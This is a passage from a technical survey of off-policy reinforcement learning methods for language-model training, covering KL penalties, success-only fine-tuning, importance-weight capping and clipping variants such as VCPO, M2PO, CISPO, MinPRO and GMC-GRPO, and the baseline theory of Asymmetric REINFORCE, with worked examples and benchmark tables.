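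A KL penalty towards µ keeps the policy near the old data. If the penalty is β KL(µ ‖ π), it is equivalent to lowering the baseline by β, by the formula above. In the earlier example, β = 0.5 reduces the push on the failure from 0.3 to 0.15, still about 150 times the on-policy push. At β = 1 the push from the failure's samples disappears. Yao, Chen and colleagues reach the same equivalence by starting from the baseline and showing that lowering it adds a term that imitates old responses, whether they were right or wrong.

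The more common penalty in language-model training compares π with a fixed reference model, π_ref, on responses sampled from π. This amounts to replacing the reward with r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so a failure's adjusted reward rises as the failure becomes less likely. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) shows that under the best policy for this penalised objective, every response has the same adjusted reward. With that value as the baseline, all advantages are zero even on old samples, so the update stops by itself.

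This penalty does use the failures, but it limits how far the policy can improve. If µ is the reference model and β = 0.5, the odds of a given success over a given failure can rise by a factor of e⁴ (about 55) before the pushes cancel. A smaller β allows more improvement but also lets the policy move further from the data.

Results on the KL penalty in large models are mixed. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that, without the penalty, the variety of a trillion-parameter model's output collapsed and its reward eventually crashed. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics. Le Roux and colleagues object that the penalty slows learning and adds another setting to tune.

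### Training on successes only

Discarding the failures leaves only Σ µ(y) log π(y) over the successes. Maximising this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. STaR (2022) and ReST (2023) do this repeatedly. In each round, the model generates answers, a filter keeps the good ones, and the trainer fine-tunes the model on them.

The objective has a maximum, so training is stable. With unlimited capacity and data, the model would learn to reproduce µ with the failures removed. If µ gave two correct answers probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, the model would end up giving them probabilities of two thirds and one third. A real model does not fully reach this because it is trained on few examples and shares its weights across questions.

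The method wastes the most computation on questions the model rarely solves. If the model solves a question one time in twenty, the trainer discards 95% of the responses. The remaining data also favour easy questions. With 20 responses each, a question the model solves 90% of the time supplies about 18 training examples, while one it solves 10% of the time supplies about two. Le Roux and colleagues argue that this could widen the performance gap between easy and hard questions.

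In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) found that training only on correct answers to multiple-choice questions did not significantly lower the likelihood of plausible wrong ones. Training on wrong answers helped the model identify them, and near misses had the most influence.

Success-only training can reduce variety too. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on only its successes or only its failures. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Training on successes raised pass@1, but for k above 8 the model did worse than before training. Training on failures improved pass@k over almost the whole range of k up to 256, and often matched PPO and GRPO.

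Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the softmax, which redistributes probability from a penalised wrong token to the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. They used nearly fresh responses, so the wrong tokens were usually likely, and the penalty had less effect as those tokens became rarer. The benefit may not carry over to old failures.

It also depends on the model already being good at the task. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that training on failures worked about as well as training on successes where the model was strong, but consistently worse on logic tasks where it was weak. Moving probability away from a mistake helps little when the model has few good alternatives.

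Discarding failures can therefore be reasonable. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that RAFT, which trains only on successes, performed competitively with GRPO and PPO. They recommend looking for more principled ways to include failures instead of using them indiscriminately.

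## Correcting stale samples with importance weights and clipping

Importance weighting keeps old failures in training but stops them from dominating the update. A failure that the current policy would almost never write has an importance ratio, ρ, close to zero, so it has almost no effect. The weighted update is correct on average, but on long text the update from a single batch can be far from that average.

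### Why the weights become uneven

The ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios, so small differences compound. If the current policy gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the old policy did, the product is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. If each probability is 1% lower, the product is about 0.00004. The expected ratio for a response sampled from µ is exactly 1, so a few enormous ratios have to balance many tiny ones. Most batches contain none of the enormous ratios, but when one appears, it outweighs all the others in its batch.

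The effective sample size measures how bad this is. As a count of rollouts instead of a fraction of the batch, it is

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Suppose one rollout in a batch of ten has a weight of 10 and the other nine have weights of 0.1. The weights sum to 10.9 and their squares sum to 100.09, so the effective sample size is 10.9² / 100.09, or about 1.2. If the weights and the gradients are only weakly correlated, the variance of the weighted update is roughly the variance of one rollout's gradient divided by the effective sample size. The update therefore has about eight times the variance of one from ten fresh rollouts.

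Longer responses make the problem much worse. Suppose each token's log-ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, so a typical token ratio differs from 1 by about 5%. With responses of 100 tokens, the effective sample size of a large batch is about 78% of the number of rollouts. With 1,000 tokens it is about 8%, and with 2,000 tokens it is below 1%.

### Smaller steps on noisier batches

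The simplest way to control large weights is to cap them, using min(ρ, c) in place of ρ. This makes the update less noisy but biased, because the rollouts with the largest ratios no longer count in full. *Stable Asynchrony* tested caps on token ratios, on their geometric mean across a response, and on whole-response ratios. A cap of 8 on the whole-response ratio delayed collapse the longest but did not prevent it.

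In one of these runs, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics with rollouts up to 10 updates old. The effective sample size declined and then collapsed. After that, the divergence between the old and current policies rose sharply, and both training reward and test accuracy fell abruptly. The same sequence occurred when a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics.

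The order of events does not prove that noisy updates cause collapse, since a policy that is changing too fast also makes its ratios uneven. Better evidence comes from acting on the effective sample size and seeing whether training survives. The team's method, VCPO (Variance Controlled Policy Optimization), keeps the cap and multiplies the learning rate by

√(ESS of this batch / ESS of an on-policy batch)

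VCPO halves the learning rate when the effective sample size falls to a quarter of its on-policy value. This follows a common practice in ordinary training of scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. VCPO calculates the effective sample size from the uncapped ratios, so capping them doesn't mask a drop.

VCPO also changes the baseline. For rollouts with weights wᵢ, rewards Rᵢ and gradients gᵢ = ∇log π(yᵢ), the constant baseline that minimises the variance of the update is

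V = Σ wᵢ² ‖gᵢ‖² Rᵢ / Σ wᵢ² ‖gᵢ‖²

In the batch of ten above, suppose the rollout with weight 10 is the only success and all gradients have the same length. The group average would set the baseline at 0.1, so the success's gradient would be multiplied by 10 × 0.9 = 9. The new formula sets the baseline at about 0.999, which reduces that multiplier to about 0.01, so a single heavily weighted rollout can no longer determine the update. The update is no longer exactly unbiased, because the trainer estimates the baseline from the same rollouts it uses to compute the update.

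The formula requires the length of every rollout's gradient, which would normally take a second pass through the network. VCPO uses only one pass, which makes each step 19% longer instead of twice as long. The table compares VCPO with synchronous training of the same 7-billion-parameter model. Countdown is a set of arithmetic puzzles, and in the AIME runs the model can call tools over several turns.

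| Task | Synchronous accuracy | VCPO accuracy | Largest staleness | GPU hours, synchronous | GPU hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 38.4% | 41.9% | 10 updates | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 10 updates | 134.4 | 92.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 2 updates | 420.2 | 168.9 |

On AIME, VCPO used 2.5 times less compute because it needed 220 updates instead of 300 and each update took about 1.8 times less compute. In a separate stress test, training remained stable with rollouts up to 128 updates old.

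Each half of VCPO improved on capping alone, and using both worked best. A fixed learning rate ten times lower also made training more stable, but the model learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. A KL penalty in the reward did not prevent collapse and lowered peak accuracy.

### What clipping discards

Under the clipping rule of PPO and GRPO, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has moved past the limit in the direction its advantage favours. This affects few tokens when rollouts are fresh, but many tokens in a stale batch are already past the limit when it arrives. For example, a token from a successful response that had probability 0.10 under µ and now has 0.15 contributes nothing, even if a further increase would raise the reward. As π moves further from µ, more of the batch stops contributing and learning stalls.

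Clipping also does not bring back a policy that has already moved too far from µ, because the gradient is zero beyond the limit. Ritter and colleagues point out that no ratio is near the limit on the first update after fresh sampling, so one large step can carry the policy well past it.

One way to avoid the stall is to clip relative to a more recent version of the model, as AReaL does with π_prox. It weights each token by π_prox/µ to correct for staleness and clips π/π_prox, so a stale batch does not start out clipped. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) includes this method among its baselines, using a snapshot of the trainer as π_prox.

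Clipping tends to remove tokens that the model was uncertain about. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity Before Collapse*, examined 90 million training tokens from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained on rollouts at least 256 updates old. The further a token's ratio was from 1, the more uncertain the model had been, on average, about which token to write. Frequently clipped tokens included "First", "Thus", "simplify" and "verify", words at which a solution starts a new step or changes direction. The model plausibly has the most to learn at these points, and its probabilities also change fastest there.

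Zheng's team then removed clipping. With the same stale rollouts, the unclipped runs at first did much better than clipped GRPO, and some of them matched training on fresh rollouts. The old rollouts therefore still contained enough information for the model to learn from, and clipping had been slowing it down. However, the unclipped runs eventually collapsed. The runs in which Tian and colleagues allowed much larger ratios also did better at first and later collapsed.

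### A limit on the whole batch

M2PO (Second-Moment Trust Policy Optimization), the method of Zheng's team, tries to keep the early gains by removing far fewer tokens. It limits the average squared log-ratio over the batch:

M₂ = (1/N) Σ (log ρₜ)² ≤ 0.04

If M₂ is above the limit, the trainer drops the token with the largest squared log-ratio, recalculates M₂ and repeats until it is within the limit. As in PPO, the rule applies only to tokens that have already moved in the direction of their advantage. If 99 tokens have not changed at all, the hundredth can be 7.4 times as likely as before (a log-ratio of 2) and stay in the update, whereas PPO would clip its ratio at 1.2.

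The square matters because positive and negative log-ratios cancel in an ordinary average. Two tokens with log-ratios of +0.5 and −0.5 average zero, as they would if the policy had not moved, but their M₂ is 0.25. If every token ratio is between 1/R and R, their variance is at most R² M₂. Higher variance lowers the effective sample size.

The team tested M2PO by storing each batch for 256 updates before using it once. During the first 256 updates, all rollouts came from the untrained model. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks, using the best checkpoint of each run. "Fresh" rollouts were up to three updates old.

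| Model | GRPO, fresh | GRPO, stale | M2PO, stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 33.0% | 30.4% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.7% | 40.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.6% | 46.7% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | 52.6% |

On the 32-billion-parameter model, stale rollouts raised the share of clipped tokens under GRPO from 0.05% to 1.22%. M2PO excluded only 0.06% of tokens. Clipping such a small share of tokens can lower accuracy by several points, which fits the finding that clipping removes the most informative ones.

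The runs in the last column used a different algorithm as well as different data, so their higher scores do not mean that stale rollouts are better than fresh ones. On the smallest model, M2PO dropped fewer tokens with stale rollouts than GRPO clipped with fresh ones.

*Stable Asynchrony* tested M2PO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a maximum staleness of only 12 updates, and training collapsed. The share of tokens M2PO kept became erratic, sometimes falling almost to zero. The paper suggests that its asynchronous system may have been harder for M2PO because it mixes rollouts of different ages, whereas Zheng's rollouts were all about the same age. The experiments also used a type of hardware known to increase the numerical mismatch between sampling and training software.

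### Weighting tokens or whole responses

CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization) does not drop any tokens. It comes from *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Each token's contribution to the update is

min(ρₜ, c) · A · ∇log π(yₜ)

The trainer treats the capped ratio as a fixed number, so the cap limits a token's effect on the update without removing it. The token whose probability rose from 0.10 to 0.15 gets a weight of 1.5 under CISPO and zero under PPO. MiniMax kept CISPO for its next models. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) explains that the weight has no lower limit above zero, so tokens that have become improbable contribute little to the update. Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE, covered below, reduces the weight this way only for failures. According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a comparison by Khatri and colleagues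 found that CISPO reached the best final performance among recent algorithms.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes CISPO's cap as trading some bias for lower variance. However, every token still contributes to the gradient, so nothing in the rule stops the policy from drifting. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026) saw CISPO collapse on an 8-billion-parameter model even without added delay. The reward dropped suddenly and the output became almost random.

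GSPO takes the opposite approach and treats the response as a single unit. It uses the geometric mean of the token ratios,

s(y) = (ρ₁ · ρ₂ · … · ρₙ)^(1/n)

and either keeps or drops the whole response. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), which introduced the method, argues that this matches the reward, since the grader also scores the whole response. Without the root, a few tokens could swing the ratio wildly, and responses of different lengths would need different limits.

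The root also changes what the ratio measures. If all 1,000 tokens of a successful response have a ratio of 1.01, the true importance ratio is about 21,000, while s is 1.01. GSPO therefore needs much tighter limits than GRPO, and Lei's team used 0.998 to 1.002. With those limits, GSPO would drop the whole response, although GRPO would keep every token.

*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies two resulting weaknesses. Dropping a response wastes all the tokens whose probabilities had barely changed, and averaging can hide a large change at a single token. In a response of 10,000 tokens, one token that has become a thousand times less likely lowers s by only 0.07%, so GSPO keeps the response, including everything after that token.

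GSPO may work mainly by excluding responses that have drifted too far, rather than by importance weighting. Yao and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with GSPO's rule for dropping responses, once with the importance weights s and once without them, and the two learning curves mostly overlapped.

### Correcting for the preceding text

Between the ratio of one token and the ratio of a whole response lies the ratio of the text up to and including that token. Lei and colleagues prove that this is the correct weight for a token's contribution:

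∇J = Σₜ E_µ[ρ₁ · ρ₂ · … · ρₜ · Aₜ ∇log π(yₜ)]

Here Aₜ is the advantage of the token given the text before it. The product accounts for how likely the current policy is to reach this point at all. It is as erratic as the whole-response ratio, especially near the end of a long text. Lei's method, MinPRO (Minimum Prefix Ratio), replaces everything before the current token with the smallest single ratio found there:

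weight = min(ρ₁, …, ρₜ₋₁) · ρₜ

The trainer then caps this weight at 5 and uses it in the same way that CISPO uses its weight. If an earlier token has become a hundred times less likely, a later token with a ratio of 1 gets a weight of 0.01 instead of 1. This matters most in failed responses, where Tian and colleagues traced the destabilising updates to the tokens after a heavily suppressed one.

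Lei's team held each batch back for two rounds of 16 updates, so the rollouts were 32 to 47 updates old. The table gives the average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks for the best checkpoint of each run.

| Method | What it limits | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | each token | 46.4% | 51.6% |
| GSPO | the whole response | 50.0% | 60.4% |
| CISPO | the weight of each token | 56.8% | 61.7% |
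| M2PO | the batch | 58.7% | 62.1% |
| MinPRO | the weight, given the text before it | 59.4% | 62.6% |

Selecting the best checkpoint favours methods that learn quickly and later become unstable, which helps explain CISPO's high score. MinPRO leads M2PO by less than a point in this table, but its training rewards were steadier. Its lead grew to 1.4 points on the 8-billion-parameter model with rollouts 64 to 79 updates old, where MinPRO scored 58.3% and Asymmetric REINFORCE scored 47.2%. With rollouts at least 256 updates old, MinPRO still scored 57.2%.

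MinPRO was not ahead on every measure. Given 128 attempts at each competition problem, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 78.3% of the problems when trained with CISPO and 77.2% when trained with MinPRO.

The team also tried other ways of summarising the ratios, again with rollouts 64 to 79 updates old. The exact product, which is the theoretically correct weight, did worst at 52.7% because of its extreme values. The arithmetic mean gave 54.0% and the geometric mean 57.3%. The minimum also has a weakness, since it can never rise as a response gets longer, so later tokens still tend to receive smaller weights than earlier ones.

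### A limit on each group of responses

He, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, return to the ratio of the whole response and ask how best to cap it. With exact weights, staleness causes no bias, only noise. A cap controls the noise but introduces bias, and the bias grows with staleness because more responses exceed the cap. Their answer is to cap the average of the ratios in a group of responses to the same prompt, instead of each ratio separately. If that average, ρ̄, exceeds 1 + ε, the method multiplies every ratio in the group by the same factor:

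α = min(1, (1 + ε) / ρ̄)

They call this group mass capping and the algorithm GMC-GRPO. Suppose that four responses have ratios of 6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which average 1.75, and that the cap is 1.4. Then α is 1.4/1.75 = 0.8, and the ratios become 4.8, 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16. An earlier method, TIC-GRPO, drops every response whose ratio exceeds the cap, so it would remove the first response and lower the average to 0.25.

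Among rules that keep the average at or below 1 + ε, He and colleagues prove that theirs minimises an upper limit on the bias while preserving the direction of each group's update. After N updates with learning rate η, the average squared length of the true gradient, which is zero when training has converged, is at most of the order of

1/(ηN) + (1 + ε)η + [(1 + ε)³ / log²(1 + 2ε)] · η⁴ τ₄

where τ₄ is the average fourth power of the staleness. The second term comes from noise, and only the third depends on staleness. For TIC-GRPO the same formula holds with log(1 + ε) − ε/(1 + ε) in place of log(1 + 2ε). At ε = 0.2 this makes the staleness term more than 400 times larger. Both formulas are worst-case limits, so the real difference between the methods may be much smaller. The proof also excludes systems that reject rollouts for taking too long.

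With rollouts 128 updates old, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 59.0% on MATH-500 with GMC-GRPO, 55.4% with TIC-GRPO and 35.3% with ordinary GRPO. With fresh rollouts, all three ended at about the same accuracy. The team then simulated an asynchronous system in which longer responses arrived later and rollouts were on average about 140 to 160 updates old. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks over repeated samples.

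| Model | GRPO | VCPO | TIC-GRPO | GMC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 21.6% | 38.8% | 37.8% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.0% | 33.6% | 51.8% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36.1% | 43.6% | 58.0% | 59.6% |

When the model always wrote its most likely token instead of sampling, TIC-GRPO was slightly ahead at 4 billion parameters. VCPO did poorly on the larger models, although it had matched synchronous training at a staleness of 128 in *Stable Asynchrony*. Like M2PO, it did much worse in someone else's system than in its developers' own.

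Group mass capping also leaves the weights in a group as uneven as before, because it multiplies them all by the same factor. In the example, the cap makes the group's update smaller, but the effective sample size of the four responses stays at about 1.3, so the first response still determines the direction of the update.

### When the advantages are stale too

The advantage Aₜ in Lei's formula for the exact gradient also depends on the policy. It should measure how well the *current* policy would do after writing token t, but the stored response shows only how the old policy continued. If a token begins a good solution method that the old model usually got wrong and the current model usually completes, the old rollouts make the token look like a mistake. Weighting the token by its own ratio, or by the ratio of the text before it, does not correct this. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call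 this problem *advantage staleness* in *COPC*.

The exact ratio of the whole response would also correct for the continuation, because it includes the later tokens. Advantage staleness is therefore one drawback of replacing that ratio with a less erratic weight.

COPC (Coupled Off-Policy Correction) builds on PPO, whose second network estimates the expected reward, Vₜ, at each point in a response. Let δⱼ be the change in this estimate when the model writes token j, with the final reward taking the place of the estimate at the end. In the settings Hu's team used, standard PPO adds up all the changes from token t onwards. COPC instead multiplies each later change by its token's ratio, clipped to a set range:

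Aₜ = δₜ + Σ_{j>t} clip(ρⱼ) · δⱼ

Suppose a token raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.6, a later error lowers it to 0.1, and the response then fails, which lowers it to 0. Standard PPO gives the first token an advantage of 0.1 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.5. If the current policy is only half as likely to make the later error, and the range permits a ratio of 0.5, COPC halves the error's effect on the first token's advantage, which becomes 0.1 − 0.25 − 0.1 = −0.25.

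COPC also drops any token whose own ratio is outside a second range, which raises the question of how strict each correction should be. If the error in a token's weight is Δ and the error in its advantage is e, the error in their product is

Δ · A + ρ · e + Δ · e

Because of the last term, the effect of one error depends on the other. Hu and colleagues therefore expected a strict setting for one correction to work best with a loose setting for the other. In tests with rollouts 8, 12 and 16 updates old, loosening the advantage correction raised accuracy when the rule for dropping tokens was strict and lowered it when the rule was loose.

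On competition mathematics with tools, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with COPC averaged 50.3% on five benchmarks. AReaL's method, the best of the others, averaged 48.3%, and COPC without the advantage correction averaged 48.1%. On questions that a 3-billion-parameter model answered by searching Wikipedia, COPC scored 44.6%, AReaL's method 41.8% and COPC without the correction 40.8%. Most of the other methods collapsed late in training on the search task, and the accuracy of COPC without the correction also dropped sharply.

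In the mathematics task, COPC remained stable with rollouts up to 64 updates old. It took about 1% longer per step than asynchronous PPO and was about 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO. However, it needs the second network that GRPO was designed to eliminate.

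## Asymmetric REINFORCE: lowering the baseline

Importance weights and clipping both compare the current policy with the one that generated the data. Asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE) makes no such comparison. It trains on old responses as if they were fresh and changes only the baseline. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, define it as gradient ascent on

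J(π) = E_µ[(r(y) − V) log π(y)]

where V is a number the trainer chooses. They recommend setting it slightly below V^µ, the average reward of the behaviour policy µ. The formula contains no importance ratio, so the trainer does not have to record probabilities under µ, and no response can dominate a batch because of an extreme ratio.

With rewards of 1 and 0, V = 0 amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the successful stale samples, and V = V^µ gives naive REINFORCE with the average reward as its baseline. Arnal and colleagues study values of V between these two. Their intuition is that a model has less to learn from failures it might never produce itself, so successes should count for more when the data come from another policy.

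### The threshold at the average reward

The theory covers a *tabular* policy, which has a separate logit for every possible response. In that case the expected update to the logit of response y is the learning rate times

µ(y)(r(y) − V) − (V^µ − V) π(y)

The first term depends only on the old data, so it stays the same until the trainer collects new responses. The second term depends on how likely the response is now. When V is below V^µ, the second term pushes the response's logit down, and this push gets stronger as the response becomes more likely, until the two terms balance.

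At V = V^µ the second term is zero. Each logit then moves at a constant speed throughout training, and the response whose logit rises fastest eventually takes all the probability. When V is above V^µ, the second term changes sign and gives responses that are already likely an extra push upwards.

Arnal and colleagues prove where the policy ends up in each case, provided that µ gives every response some probability and the learning rate is not too high:

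- If V < V^µ, the policy converges to π*(y) = max(0, µ(y)(r(y) − V) − τ) / (V^µ − V). The number τ is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. The starting policy makes no difference.
- If V = V^µ, only the responses with the largest value of µ(y)(r(y) − V) survive, usually just one. If several tie, they keep their relative probabilities from the starting policy.
- If V > V^µ, the outcome depends on the starting policy. A response y can survive only if µ(y)(r(y) − V) + (V − V^µ) is greater than µ(z)(r(z) − V) for every response z.

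When V is below V^µ, a response stays in the *support*, the set of responses with non-zero probability, only if µ(y)(r(y) − V) exceeds the cutoff τ. A response that is rare under µ can therefore drop out even if it has the highest reward. Raising V never adds a response to the support and often removes some. If V is below the lowest possible reward, every response stays in the support.

This result explains how AsymRE can be stable even though its loss has no lower bound. The logits of the eliminated failures keep falling indefinitely, and the loss falls with them. The probabilities still converge, because once a response has almost no probability, lowering its logit further barely changes the probabilities of the other responses.

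### Three responses

Suppose µ gives three responses probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, as in the earlier three-action example, but their rewards are now 0, 0.6 and 1. The average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46.

With V = 0.46, the values of µ(y)(r(y) − V) are −0.138, 0.084 and 0.054. The middle response has the largest value, so it ends up with all the probability. The average reward rises to 0.60, but the best response now has zero probability. If the trainer now samples from this policy, it gets only the middle response, and no later update can bring the best one back.

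With V = 0.2, the three values are −0.06, 0.24 and 0.08, and V^µ − V is 0.26. Setting τ = 0.03 makes the probabilities add up to 1:

π* = (0, 0.21/0.26, 0.05/0.26) ≈ (0, 0.81, 0.19)

The average reward is now 0.68, and the best response has almost doubled its probability.

With V = 0.6, which is above the average, the policy can converge to either the middle or the best response, depending on where it starts. It converges to the middle one if it starts at µ and to the best one if it starts with equal probabilities for the two.

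How long the trainer uses the old data also matters. At V = 0.46 and a learning rate of 1, each update raises the odds of the middle response over the best one by about 3%. After 10 updates the odds have risen by only a third, and fresh samples would still contain the best response fairly often. After 250 updates they have risen about 1,800-fold. Arnal and colleagues conclude that, in general, the more off-policy the training, the lower the baseline has to be.

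### Repeated rounds

In practice the trainer refreshes µ from time to time. The second theorem models each refresh as a new round, in which the limit policy of the previous round becomes the behaviour policy. It shows that, for a fixed V below V^µ, the average reward never falls from one round to the next, and the policy concentrates exponentially fast on responses that share a single reward value. This value is the highest possible reward exactly when V is below a critical baseline V₀, which depends on µ.

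The proof that the reward never falls is short. Rearranging the formula for the limit policy gives the reward of any surviving response:

r(y) = V + [(V^µ − V) π*(y) + τ] / µ(y)

Averaging this over π* gives

V + (V^µ − V) Σ π*(y)²/µ(y) + τ Σ π*(y)/µ(y)

The first sum is at least 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and τ is never negative, so the expression is at least V^µ. If V is above V^µ, V^µ − V is negative, so the argument fails and the average reward can fall.

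All elimination happens in the first round. Every response that survives it has a reward above V, and from then on the cutoff τ is zero. In each later round, the odds of a response y over a response z are multiplied by

(r(y) − V) / (r(z) − V)

In the example with V = 0.2, the odds of the best response over the middle one double each round, since (1 − 0.2)/(0.6 − 0.2) = 2. The table applies the two theorems to other baselines.

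| Baseline V | Probabilities after one round | Average reward after one round | Rounds until the best response reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.21, 0.66, 0.14 | 0.53 | 29 |
| 0 | 0, 0.78, 0.22 | 0.69 | 13 |
| 0.2 | 0, 0.81, 0.19 | 0.68 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 0, 0.96, 0.04 | 0.61 | 9 |
| 0.45 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.60 | never |
| 0.46 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.60 | never |

The critical baseline V₀ here is 0.40. A baseline just below the average reward of 0.46 guarantees that the policy improves, but it is not low enough to guarantee that the policy keeps the best response.

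When the baseline V is far below all the rewards, every response gets nearly the same weight, so the model mostly learns to imitate µ. This makes training safe but slow. With V = −1, the odds of the best response over the middle one rise by a factor of only 2/1.6 = 1.25 per round, and with V = −10 by less than 4%. The proof also requires a learning rate below 1/(V^µ − V), which forces smaller steps as V falls.

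### One hundred options

Arnal and colleagues first tested the theory on a *bandit*, a problem in which the policy repeatedly chooses among fixed options, each with its own average reward. They used 100 options and drew their average rewards at random between 0 and 1. The behaviour policy's probabilities did not depend on these rewards. It chose the most common option about 9.5% of the time and the rarest about 0.0005% of the time, and its average reward was about 0.54. They used exact expected updates, so there was no sampling noise.

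When the policy trained on data from µ alone, its final reward generally rose as the baseline V increased towards a value somewhat below 0.54. The final reward never exceeded about 0.89 with any baseline, although the best option was worth 0.999. When V was below V^µ, the policy kept some probability on many options. When V reached V^µ, it kept only one, a change the team calls a phase transition.

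By the paper's own formula, the policy is already down to a single option slightly before V reaches V^µ, as in the three-response example. With 100 options, the last part of the decrease in the number of options left happens within such a narrow range of V that it looks like a sudden drop.

They then ran 40 rounds of 500 updates, refreshing µ after each round. With V below 0.54, the reward improved from round to round. Baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 led to a worse final policy than baselines of 0.5 or less, as the theorem predicts for values between V₀ and V^µ. With V at or above V^µ, the policy settled on one mediocre option in the first round and never recovered.

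### From one problem to many prompts

A language model answers many prompts, and each has its own average reward. With rewards of 1 and −1, a fixed baseline of 0 would be below the average for prompts the model usually solves and above it for prompts it usually fails. Arnal and colleagues therefore measure the baseline from each prompt's own average. For a group of eight responses the advantage is

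Aᵢ = rᵢ − (V̂ + δV)

where V̂ is the average reward of the group and δV is a constant shift. The critical value is then δV = 0 for every prompt. V̂ is a noisy estimate when it comes from only eight responses, but the noise does not move this threshold. On average, including a response's own reward in V̂ only shrinks the unshifted part of the update by one eighth.

The shift changes the advantages unevenly:

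| Correct responses out of 8 | δV = 0: success, failure | δV = −0.1: success, failure | δV = −0.5: success, failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | –, 0 | –, +0.1 | –, +0.5 |
| 1 | +1.75, −0.25 | +1.85, −0.15 | +2.25, +0.25 |
| 4 | +1, −1 | +1.1, −0.9 | +1.5, −0.5 |
| 7 | +0.25, −1.75 | +0.35, −1.65 | +0.75, −1.25 |
| 8 | 0, – | +0.1, – | +0.5, – |

A shift of −0.1 reduces the weight of each failure by 40% on a prompt the model rarely solves, but by only 6% on a prompt it usually solves. When all eight responses are wrong, the model learns nothing from the prompt under GRPO, but AsymRE gives each response a small positive advantage, which trains the model to repeat it. With a shift of −0.5, wrong responses also get a positive advantage when one response in eight is right.

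In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) criticise baseline shifts for this unevenness. A shift changes the balance between successes and failures, but also how much influence easy and hard prompts have, so an experiment that varies only the shift cannot show which change matters.

### Results on Llama and Qwen

The main experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school-level math problems. The trainer refreshed µ every 250 updates, so the responses were up to 249 updates old. Each update used 128 responses of at most 2,048 tokens. The team tried eight shifts from −0.5 to +0.3 and averaged three runs for each.

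When the shift was negative, accuracy on the training problems generally increased as the shift approached zero. Test accuracy followed the same pattern less strongly. With a shift of zero or more, both accuracies eventually collapsed, and they collapsed sooner with larger shifts. At zero, they collapsed only at the very end of the run. Qwen2.5 3B gave similar results.

Because the runs with no shift failed so late, the team repeated the comparison with seven independent runs per setting. All seven runs with δV = 0 collapsed, while those with δV = −0.1 remained stable. The team suggests a shift of about −0.1 but says that definite conclusions need larger experiments.

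A baseline shift of −0.1 is for rewards of 1 and −1. For rewards of 1 and 0, the equivalent shift is −0.05, because the gap between success and failure is half as large.

The theory predicts a threshold at zero, and the models did collapse on one side of it. But the experiment locates the threshold only roughly, because it tested no value between −0.1 and 0. It also lasted only about 2,000 updates, or eight refreshes, so a run that would collapse after 5,000 updates would have counted as stable.

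The learning rate was also very low, at 6 × 10⁻⁸. Lei and colleagues used 10⁻⁶, about 17 times as much, when they compared MinPRO with other methods. Each update in the AsymRE experiments therefore probably changed the model much less, so a staleness of 249 updates may correspond to a much smaller change in the policy than it would in other work.

### What the tabular theory leaves out

The theory does not predict that accuracy will collapse. Take the earlier prompt with two correct answers, which have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 under µ, so that V^µ is 0.3 with rewards of 1 and 0. At V = 0, which is success-only training, the policy gives them probabilities of two thirds and one third. At V = 0.2 the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and from about V = 0.22 only the more common answer remains. All three policies are always correct, so in this example a baseline that is too high reduces the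 variety of answers but not accuracy.

Arnal and colleagues argue that a language model needs that variety because it has to answer many different prompts with the same weights. If it narrows to one response per training prompt, it may overfit and do badly on new problems. In their runs, the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability, fell faster with higher baselines.

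Overfitting would more easily explain a fall in test accuracy than a fall in accuracy on the training problems. The training collapse is more consistent with old failures doing damage through shared weights, which a tabular policy does not have. A shift of −0.1 weakens the updates from those failures but does not remove them, so the theorem does not guarantee that a language model will remain stable at that setting.

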